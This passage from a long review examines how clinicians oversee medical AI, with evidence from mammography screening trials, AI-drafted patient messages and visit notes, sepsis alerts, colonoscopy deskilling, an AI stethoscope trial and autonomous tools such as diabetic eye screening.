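Radiologists using Vara's viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged normal, 30 seconds on an untagged scan and 99 seconds on one that set off the safety net. The last figure is hard to compare with the others because it can include a second look after the warning. A mammogram has four images, so 16 seconds is about four seconds per image. The study could not time readings without AI, so it doesn't show how long the same scans would have taken without the tag.

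Reading tagged scans quickly makes sense if they rarely contain cancer, which seems to be the case. Across both groups, radiologists found about 1.7 cancers in every 10,000 tagged scans and 142 in every 10,000 of the others. They spent much longer on a few tagged scans, which raised the mean reading time to 39 seconds. At that average, reading every tagged scan in the AI group once would take about 1,700 hours. Radiologists found 20 cancers in those scans, or one for every 84 hours of reading, compared with one for every 71 minutes in the untagged scans.

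The radiologists also didn't simply approve the tags. They sent 8,032 tagged scans in the AI group to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women. For each cancer they found this way, they recalled about 94 women who turned out not to have one. By the break-even condition, reviewing tagged scans does more good than harm only if missing a cancer is more than about 94 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. Many people would accept that ratio, but among untagged scans there were only about five unnecessary recalls per cancer.

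Tagging scans as normal may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. The software also rated the scans in the comparison group, where neither reader used Vara's viewer to submit a report. Radiologists in that group found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 scans that the software rated normal, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. At the higher rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers among the tagged scans instead of 20.

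That difference is only just large enough to be unlikely by chance, and it may also reflect how radiologists used the software. A radiologist who saw something odd in a tagged scan might have switched to the other viewer to report it, which would have moved some cancers into the comparison group. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled a slightly larger share of tagged scans (1.2% against 1.1%), which doesn't fit the idea that they had stopped looking.

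Eisemann and colleagues suggest that normal tags "may exploit automation bias" to prevent needless recalls. If so, the bias could also lead radiologists to dismiss a real cancer. The safety net carries less of this risk because the radiologist judges the scan first.

So 16 seconds looks like a sensible use of time but a weak check on the AI. Nobody can calculate the detection rate until follow-up shows how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed, which takes two to three years. The data also come from the radiologists' first months with the software. With experience, they could read faster and trust the tag more.

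### What the unread scenario can establish

A programme could skip readings that add so little. Eisemann and colleagues modelled this by treating every tagged scan as a final normal result and removing any recalls and cancers that came from reading it. In this model, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the comparison group, recalls were 15% lower, and the number of scans to read fell by 56.7%. Reading time would fall by less, about 43% at the study's average reading times, because the tagged scans were quicker to read.

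This is only weak support for leaving scans unread. The gain in detection comes from the safety net, which a programme could use while still reading every scan. Leaving scans unread causes the small drop from 17.6% to 16.7%. The model also counts a cancer as lost only if radiologists found it under the study's conditions, often in a brief look at a scan already labelled normal, and careful reading might have found more.

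The model also assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did in the study. Without the tagged scans, about one scan in 64 would contain a cancer instead of one in 155. People find a larger share of what they look for when it is more common, so detection might improve. But a radiologist who reads only difficult scans all day may tire sooner.

A bigger gap is that the model can't show what happens when the software gets worse. Radiologists who read the tagged scans would eventually notice if obvious cancers began to appear among them. If nobody reads them, the first sign might be women finding lumps between screenings. This is a practical risk, because the software was updated ten times during PRAIM, and three of those updates changed the AI models.

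### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The random assignment avoids PRAIM's main weakness. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Lund University, which ran the trial, says the AI also marked suspicious findings on the images.

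With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That reduction implies that only about one scan in eight still had two readers. Sánchez reports that the recall rate in the first 80,033 women was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. It compares rates of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be from 35% fewer interval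 cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20%, and it narrowly did.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding harmless cancers raises it too. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the rate of interval cancers was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower. The other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening or might never have caused trouble. Reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the duct. The next round of screening should make this clearer, because a programme that finds cancers earlier should find fewer later.

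Readers in the Nottingham experiment missed many cancers that the AI had left unmarked. Radiologists in MASAI may have missed some the same way, but these would count as interval cancers once diagnosed, and the number of interval cancers did not rise measurably. A single radiologist with AI can therefore replace two radiologists for most scans, at least in a programme like Sweden's. MASAI had no group in which AI read alone, so it can't show how much that one radiologist contributed.

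### Copenhagen's single reader and Córdoba's unread scans

The Copenhagen region has used a similar arrangement in routine screening since November 2021. AI is the first reader of low-risk scans and one radiologist is the second. A radiologist always makes the final decision. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026) reports that readings fell by a third and that the cancer detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. These figures compare two periods, and longer gaps between screenings may have contributed.

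Up to the end of 2022, radiologists in Copenhagen recalled 215 women from 53,438 low-risk scans and found 14 cancers. That is about 14 unnecessary recalls per cancer, compared with 94 for PRAIM's tagged scans. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which the radiologists could see but the AI could not.

The cardiologists who worked with AMIE had a similar advantage. Giving the AI the earlier images may not be enough to offset this advantage. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which earlier images did not significantly improve another AI's accuracy.

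AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an early simulation of leaving low-risk scans unread. Skipping the lowest-scoring 60% of scans would have missed none of the cancers that screening found, skipping 70% would have missed 0.3%, and skipping 80% would have missed 2.6%. In the Norwegian study, cutting human reading by about 70% would have missed 2.7%. The share of scans that can safely go unread evidently depends on the software and the population, so a programme can't take its threshold from someone else's simulation.

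The AITIC trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, is the nearest thing to a live test. Allegretto reports the March 2026 results in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI strategy cleared low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them and sent the rest to two radiologists with AI support. It cut the reading workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but also raised recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%.

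Every scan in the Córdoba trial also went through ordinary double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page from the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, so none of the women depended on the AI alone. The trial therefore measured the harm that leaving scans unread by humans would have caused, without exposing anyone to it.

| Programme or study | Who reads low-risk scans | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | Recall rate, with AI and without | Fewer readings |
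|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, Germany | Two radiologists | 6.7 and 5.7 | 3.7% and 3.8% | None |
| MASAI, Sweden | One radiologist | 6.4 and 5.0 | 2.2% and 2.0% (interim) | 44% |
| Copenhagen | One radiologist | 8.2 and 7.0 | 2.5% and 3.1% | 33.5% |
| AITIC, Spain | Nobody, in the AI strategy | 7.3 and 6.3 | 5.5% and 4.8% | 63.6% |

The extra recalls in Córdoba would use up part of the time saved. Vejborg estimates that one recall takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings. For every 1,000 women, the AI strategy saves about 1,270 readings and adds seven recalls, which would take as much work as 210 to 350 readings.

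In routine care, a human reads every scan in all of these programmes, and the newest large trial, the UK's EDITH, doesn't propose to change that. EDITH has begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will test whether AI can replace one of the two readers, according to *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) in the Ghanaian newspaper The New Statesman. Norway's randomised trial also uses AI scores to decide whether one or two readers are needed, according to Open Access Government's *Artificial intelligence AI in mammographic screening in Norway* (2024).

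### Why other fields will find this hard to copy

Reading screening mammograms is an unusually narrow task. Every woman has the same standard views taken of each breast, and the reader chooses between two answers. A doctor checking a drafted visit note or treatment plan has to look for many kinds of error at once, and no single score can separate the safe drafts from the risky ones.

Screening programmes also knew how well they were performing before AI arrived. Denmark has published recall and cancer detection rates for each round of screening since 2008. When Copenhagen raised its threshold for low risk in May 2022, Vejborg could see that the recall rate fell from 2.72% to 2.29%. Most hospitals did not know how often their doctors' notes or diagnoses were wrong before they bought an AI tool, so they have no earlier error rate to compare with the tool's.

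Following up missed cancers matters just as much, but it is slow even here. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its interval cancer results in 2026, by which time newer software was available. A newer version that does better on the cancers radiologists already find may not do better on the ones they miss. In the Norwegian comparison of versions, the one MASAI used gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found by screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. A later version gave its highest score to 93.5% and 44.5%, respectively.

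The second reader may be the hardest feature of breast screening to reproduce elsewhere in medicine. In 59% of PRAIM's AI group, only one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer, so the other read the scan without seeing the AI's assessment. MASAI and Copenhagen saved time by removing a second reader, which most of medicine never had. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted note or approves a suggested dose is usually the only person checking it, so if that check were removed, no person would review it.

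## Oversight in routine care when clinicians are short of time

Doctors usually check AI-drafted messages and notes between patients, and many writers expect the checking to suffer. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes clinicians as already working at the limits of their time and attention, and AHRQ lists time pressure and high workload among the conditions that encourage automation bias. Neither measured this effect in clinicians using AI at work. Studies of routine care mostly record how often clinicians use, edit or ignore the AI's output, and some also record how long they take. Hardly any record how busy the clinicians were, so they can't show directly whether supervision gets worse as workload increases.

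### Drafted replies to patients

In the most direct test of whether doctors catch errors in drafts, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* reports that the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. They sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. In roughly another quarter of cases, a doctor edited the draft but left the error in, so an edit does not show that the doctor checked the draft properly. The doctors caught about one-third of the errors, close to the rate for the stretched reviewer in the earlier example, although the experiment did not compare busy doctors with unhurried ones.

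*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, most of them simulations. Clinicians in live pilots behave differently, mainly because they ignore most of the drafts. Four of the live pilots report figures for draft use or clinicians' time.

| Clinics in the pilot | Size | Share of drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
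| Primary care, dermatology, oncology, psychiatry | 27 physicians, later joined by 17 nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% | Not measured |
| Primary care and specialties | 21,323 drafts | 12% | Staff impressions only |
| Primary care and digestive diseases | 162 staff | 20% | No change in reading, writing or reply time |
| Primary care | 10,679 replies | Not measured | More time reading, no change in time replying |

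In the first of these pilots, clinicians used only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a Dutch pilot with 100 clinicians, where uptake looks higher. They started from the draft in 58% of their 919 replies, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only about a quarter of all replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits. Clinicians therefore seem to have rarely approved drafts blindly. But these figures don't show whether the messages they sent were correct, and the simulated inbox is a reason not to assume they were.

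The two pilots that timed the work found that AI drafts saved no time. Doctors have to read the draft, which is often longer than what they would write themselves. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, the AI wrote 103 words about a patient's knee and elbow pain, and the physician sent 59. Yet in the pilot with 162 staff, scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly even without a time saving. Starting from a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page. The lack of a time saving is also mildly reassuring about supervision, since doctors who merely clicked "send" should have been quicker.

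Most of these pilots used GPT-4, and clinicians will presumably use more of the drafts as models improve. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors and found that AI drafts still often needed edits, though a method they developed reduced the editing by 26% (Patient Care Online, 2026). If later systems reduce it much further, doctors will have more drafts that look ready to send, and Biro and colleagues' participants missed most errors in such drafts.

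In one of the simulations that Hu and colleagues reviewed, radiation oncologists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's replies to hypothetical cancer patients carried a risk of severe harm or death. Bitterman, who worked on that study, told Mass General Brigham that clinicians who rely more on the models could miss errors this serious.

Changing how doctors edit AI drafts involves a similar trade-off. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing AI drafts themselves, or telling the AI what to change. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than editing directly, but it introduced errors, and editing directly was more precise. This is one of the few studies here that examined both workload and errors, though nine doctors are too few to show how large the trade-off is.

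A company can also let a chatbot answer patients and have a physician check the replies soon afterwards. Brodeur and colleagues mention that a physician must rate each reply from Mo, Alan Health's chatbot, within 15 minutes. The deadline limits how long an error can stand, but it doesn't ensure that the physician reads carefully.

### AI-written visit notes

Ambient AI records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the visit note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* measured editing in 960 such notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the AI's words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. These figures don't show whether physicians left a note unchanged because it was accurate or because they hadn't read it.

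The average share of words edited ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Some of this variation reflects specialty, since ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34% of words and family doctors 8%. The rest could come from personal style or from how carefully physicians checked the notes. The software vendor supplied editing figures for only 13% of the pilot's 7,545 notes, so editing may have differed in the others.

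When clinicians do edit, they mostly correct substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed 200 visits and found that the most common edits concerned orders such as tests and procedures (40%), symptoms (30%), prescriptions (27%) and descriptions of diagnoses (26%), while only 7% concerned language style. Clinicians are evidently catching factual problems in these notes. Calculating a detection rate would also require comparing the signed notes with recordings of the visits and counting the errors that remained.

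*For the record*, a review of AI documentation, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Mistakes in transcribed dictation often read oddly, but a language model's summary may leave out a symptom altogether, and according to the review, omissions are particularly hard to find.

The clinician's memory of the visit is the main protection against omissions in an AI-drafted note, and AI may weaken that memory. AHRQ points to the generation effect, in which people remember information better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it. It suggests that clinicians who no longer write their notes might therefore remember less about the patient when they check the draft, but it gives no measurements of this in clinicians.

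Signing notes sooner should help. In a network of emergency departments, clinicians finished AI-assisted notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted or kept for observation and 6 hours earlier for those they sent home, according to *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*. But among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both ways, median active editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the simulations that *For the record* cites, editing a draft took a mean of 4.5 minutes. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend 90 minutes editing drafts, even though hospitals often buy these tools to save time.

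Those purchases have saved modest amounts of time. Studies have found savings of between almost nothing and 22 minutes a day, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, and Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, questions the return on saving six minutes. A hospital that expected larger savings when it bought the software may still be tempted to book more patients, which would leave clinicians less time to check the AI's output.

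Few researchers have examined that risk, because those who measure how long the work takes seldom also count errors. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) cites the example of a trial covering 8,527 visits that measured documentation time and burnout but not whether the notes were accurate or complete.

### Warning scores and the nurses who answer them

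A warning system interrupts clinicians instead of waiting for them to check a draft. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals installed. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a validation at a large academic hospital, published by Wong and colleagues in 2021, in which the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays. About 7% of stays involved sepsis, so among 1,000 stays the model would alert staff to about 180, of which only about 22 would involve sepsis. Epic says that other studies found its model improved outcomes, and that a newer version performs better.

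With seven false alarms for every real one, a clinician who ignores an alert will usually be right. Overrides were common long before AI, and a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts in ordering systems, most of which followed simple rules. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes a "silent override", in which clinicians learn to ignore recommendations they find unreliable. The commentary offers no data on how often this happens with AI, and an override rate alone wouldn't show whether it was a problem. If 90% of alerts are false, dismissing 90% could be good judgement, but only if the clinician dismisses the false ones.

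A nurse is often the first person to answer an alert, and may have less authority than a doctor to reject it. Scientific American describes the case of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. A sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, and hospital protocol called for immediate intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and feared that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might then fill her lungs. The charge nurse told Hart to follow the protocol, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead.

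Hart noticed the problem immediately, but correcting it depended on Hart refusing to comply and on a doctor who happened to be nearby. If hospital rules require nurses to follow an alert, how often they spot errors matters less than whether they can act on their doubts. This is one person's account of one case, and the hospital declined to discuss it.

Alerts also create work. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every alert, so nurses leave patients already known to be at high risk. Mitchell's employer, Kaiser Permanente, says it tests and monitors its tools rigorously and that care teams make the decisions.

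At UC Davis Health in California, nurses in a bone marrow transplant unit tried the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, found its alerts too vague to act on and said that nurses noticed the sickest patients sooner than the device did. The hospital dropped it after about a year because it offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. Pilots should end this way when a tool doesn't help, though neither Beebe nor the hospital gave figures for the nurses' extra work.

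Mount Sinai in New York reports that Sofiya, an AI agent that calls patients before heart procedures, saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse there, testified to the city council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. It is unclear whether the hospital subtracted the time spent checking from the 200 hours.

### Workload and burnout in radiology

Radiology has more AI tools than any other specialty, so if AI eases clinicians' workload, the effect should appear there first. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) found limited and conflicting evidence on AI and burnout. In a survey of 6,726 Chinese radiologists, 40.9% of those who used AI had burnout, compared with 38.6% of those who did not. The association between AI use and burnout was stronger among radiologists with a heavy workload or a low opinion of AI. Another Chinese survey found less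 burnout among those who had used AI for longer.

Neither survey can show cause and effect. Overworked departments may be quicker to buy AI, and radiologists who burn out may leave before they become long-term users. The evidence on whether AI saves time is not much clearer. Parikh and Lexa cite a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. About two-thirds of the studies that measured time reported a saving, but the reviewers found no significant effect when they pooled 12 comparable studies. More than half of the 48 studies had an actual or potential conflict of interest.

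Can and Nawabi (2026), in *Between automation and alienation*, suggest that AI can shift radiologists into "supervision mode", in which constant checking replaces the work that AI saves. They also worry that if AI takes the easy scans, radiologists will lose the short periods of light work that let them recover. Both ideas are plausible, but Can and Nawabi argue for them without measuring either. The surveys measured workload or burnout without testing whether tired radiologists miss more of the AI's errors. The experiments with planted errors did roughly the reverse, testing whether people missed the errors without measuring workload or burnout.

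### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

The fastest documented approvals by doctors come from insurance. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described PxDx, a system at the American insurer Cigna. It compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis code. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of acceptable matches, a company doctor could sign the denial without opening the patient's file.

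According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials together. Doctors may therefore have denied many of the claims without looking at them individually.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. A patient can still be left with the bill. Cigna also said that the system matches codes using simple sorting technology, not AI. The published description supports this, since comparing two codes with a list requires no machine learning.

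The case therefore shows that a required human signature can become a formality when a company designs the process for speed, but it is not evidence about AI. By the search formula used earlier, a reviewer who needs two minutes on average to find an error would find 1% of errors in 1.2 seconds. The documents recorded review time but did not show how many denials were wrong. Appeals would reveal only some of the mistakes, and Cigna expected about 5% of people to appeal.

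The doctors' workload is also a poor explanation for what happened at Cigna. A hospital doctor may skim a draft because patients are waiting, but Cigna designed its system to let doctors sign off in batches. More time would not have improved the review unless Cigna had also required them to open the files.

### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

Some of the most direct evidence on deskilling comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, where doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the video, as part of a trial in which the AI was on or off depending on the examination date.

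*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

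The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so other changes between the two periods could explain the drop. Workload is an obvious candidate, since the study counted 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI, an increase of 74%. Busier doctors may look less carefully whether or not they have come to depend on AI. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment did not capture.

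Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before AI was introduced. Deskilling could produce this pattern if the AI made up for only part of the lost ability. A rise in workload or a change in patients could also produce it, by lowering detection rates both with and without AI.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with this much experience to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something, and paid less attention when it was off. If so, their performance might recover after a few weeks without it. The harm to patients examined during those weeks would be the same, but the hospital could respond by not switching the AI on and off for the same doctor, whereas lost skill would require retraining.

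Later work, including Sánchez's review, has not settled the matter. Penda's clinical officers seemed to improve with AI, but they did the whole task themselves before the AI gave feedback, whereas the colonoscopy AI helped during the search. That difference may affect skill more than how long a clinician has used AI. To test the Polish result properly, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a long period, record how many patients each doctor saw, and then test them all without AI.

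### The stethoscope that most practices stopped using

Clinicians may also leave an AI tool unused. TRICORDER, a British trial, gave 96 general practices a stethoscope that records heart sounds and a 15-second electrical trace, while 109 practices carried on as usual (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*). Three algorithms check the recordings for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease.

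Over 12 months, 972 clinicians used the AI stethoscope for 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each. The average practice used it two or three times a week. By the end, 70% of the practices had stopped using it or used it only infrequently, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*.

The early publicity was more encouraging than the final result. The foundation reported that people examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure within a year. But clinicians chose whom to examine, presumably people with symptoms. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand statistics blog, points out that the early publicity was based on a conference presentation. It adds that doctors can often detect an irregular rhythm from the pulse and already listen for signs of heart failure, so the device had to outperform a doctor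 with an ordinary stethoscope.

The fair comparison, between all the practices that received the stethoscope and all those that did not, showed no benefit. Practices that received it had 0.94 times the rate of new heart failure diagnoses of those that did not (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Giving practices the stethoscope is therefore unlikely to have raised diagnoses by more than 2%, and may have had no effect.

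The research team blames low use, which is a reasonable explanation because the number of examinations equalled less than 2% of the number of patients registered at the practices. In Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries*, Kelshiker says the device added steps to routine care and connected poorly with electronic records. Low use can't be the full explanation if the device is also less useful than the early figures implied. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to a follow-up blood test or heart scan. Each false alarm meant more work for the practice and worry for the patient. The researchers asked clinicians what made the device hard to use, but the published results don't show how much time it added.

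Time pressure could lead clinicians to leave an AI tool unused in one setting and approve its output uncritically in another, depending on which is quicker. A hurried doctor may accept a draft in the reply box that can be sent with one click, but do without a separate stethoscope that has to be fetched and connected. This would also explain why Penda's clinical officers could easily disregard good advice, since acting on a red alert took longer than acknowledging it. Nobody has tested the idea by varying the number of steps while holding the AI's accuracy constant, but hospitals could do so fairly cheaply.

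### Oversight after a system goes live

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Such a mechanism might collect clinicians' corrections, track the AI's accuracy over time, and give someone the authority to change the system or switch it off. It is separate from case-by-case review.

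Yesil's conclusion that human oversight disappears when the software goes live is stronger than the review can support. Twelve studies are a small sample, hospitals may monitor a system without describing it in a research paper, and clinicians may have been checking every output. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, concluded more cautiously that oversight after deployment exists but is poorly specified and uneven. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* adds that the best evidence on live monitoring comes from a few studies, mostly in rich countries and technically advanced services such as radiology.

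According to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare*, a 2025 survey-based study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota found that about 65% of American hospitals used AI-assisted predictive tools. Only two-thirds of those had assessed the tools' accuracy, and fewer had looked for bias. More than one American hospital in five was therefore using predictions whose accuracy it had not checked. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 were later recalled, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

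The pattern in the 12 studies has exceptions. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* describes an AI agent built into an electronic health record. The agent's operators combine controlled experiments, scoring of its answers, live feedback from clinicians, and tracking of technical faults and costs. The paper presents this as the first published example of one continuous system that combines all these methods.

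*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) draws on 350,000 conversations in which an AI coached people between therapy sessions. It advises against having clinicians review every message, because they would tire and make mistakes, and against occasional unplanned checks, because these would miss important failures. It says a good system should show that reviewers' findings lead to changes, such as new thresholds for flagging a conversation. The advice about fatigue is sensible, but it rests on a design assumption that the paper did not measure.

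Hospitals could measure whether clinicians' checks of AI outputs get worse as the number they handle in a day grows, mostly using records they already keep. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking alert rates, override rates, false alarms and procedure times after deployment. If a hospital also recorded how many outputs each clinician had handled that day, and had experts recheck a sample of them, it could compare the tenth check with the two-hundredth.

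## Clinical systems that act without review of each case

A few clinical systems already give patients a result or change a dose before a clinician has looked at the case. Each does a narrow task and hands unusual cases to a person. They differ in what their makers had to prove beforehand and in how quickly anyone would notice if they began to fail.

### Eye screening for people with diabetes

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and people may not notice until they have lost some sight. People with diabetes therefore need an eye examination every year. In the United States this usually means a referral to a specialist, who finds no disease most of the time, as an executive of the company IDx explains in Becker's Hospital Review's *Autonomous vs. Assistive AI*. In 2018 the FDA authorised the company's system, IDx-DR, to do the test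 in a primary care clinic without a specialist reading the images.

The authorisation covered people aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Pregnant women, people who have had laser treatment on the retina, and anyone with symptoms such as persistent vision loss should see a specialist instead. At the clinic, an assistant with a few hours' training photographs both eyes with a specified camera. If the pictures are too poor, the software gives no grade and the assistant tries again, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If the new pictures are still too poor, the patient goes to a specialist.

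If the software detects more than mild retinopathy in a usable set of pictures, the clinic refers the patient to a specialist. If it doesn't, the patient comes back for another test in 12 months. Referral is a safe default because the disease usually develops slowly enough that the patient can wait for an appointment. The yearly test can also catch disease the system missed earlier, provided the patient returns.

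The maker accepts liability for the system's errors and carries malpractice insurance. Under AMA policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI should do the same, according to Penultimate (2026), an investor's newsletter. The primary care doctor is therefore less exposed to liability than the endocrinologist assessing the thyroid nodule, who is responsible for software that someone else built. The clinic still has to test the right patients and make sure referred patients get appointments.

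Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) ran the trial behind the authorisation, with 900 people at ten primary care sites. The system detected 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy, against a preset minimum of 85%, and correctly cleared 91% of those without it, against a minimum of 82.5%. About a quarter of the participants had the condition, so among 1,000 similar people the system would miss about 30 cases and refer about 70 people needlessly. Specialists determined who had the condition from more detailed images of the same eyes, so the results did not depend on whether a doctor agreed with the software. The results apply to the 2018 version of the system.

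Few clinics seem to have adopted AI eye screening. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched American insurance claims and found that it was one of only two uses of AI devices with more than 10,000 claims by mid-2023. That number is still very small for a country where more than 30 million people have diabetes. Medicare pays for the test, but an ophthalmologist told Penultimate that the devices are rarely used.

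More people get tested when clinics offer the AI test. Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 164 young people below the authorised age. Everyone offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed it, but only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist were examined within six months. For most of the referred group, the realistic alternative to an unreviewed AI result was therefore to have no result in that time.

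### Chest X-rays, skin lesions and insulin

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report some chest X-rays by itself. It issues a report only when it rates an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read the rest. Hospitals are meant to try it first on old X-rays and then with radiologists checking its reports.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist's review, using X-rays from 1,529 patients in Danish hospitals. The software detected 99% of the abnormal X-rays, but of the 130 it would have reported as normal, ten were abnormal, one critically so. The radiologists' original reports had missed a much larger share of the abnormalities. Radiologists would have had under 9% fewer X-rays to read, because most of these patients were ill. The reduction would be larger at a clinic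 that mostly X-rays healthy people.

Some British hospitals use DERM, made by Skin Analytics, to assess patients for skin cancer. Staff take a magnified photograph of a suspicious mole, and DERM classifies it by likely diagnosis. A dermatologist sees patients whose lesions look worrying, while those with lesions it classifies as harmless can go home. At first, a dermatologist also reviewed the lesions that DERM had cleared. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS, recommended that the NHS use DERM while collecting further evidence over three years. A person sent home with a missed melanoma has no yearly test that might catch it, so safety depends on that person noticing a change and returning.

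Automated insulin delivery acts directly on the body. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a pump adjusts the insulin dose without anyone approving it. Most systems still need the user to enter meals. The person with diabetes is on the loop and is also the fallback when an alarm sounds, even at night. If the sensor's signal drops out, the pump can return to a preset rate.

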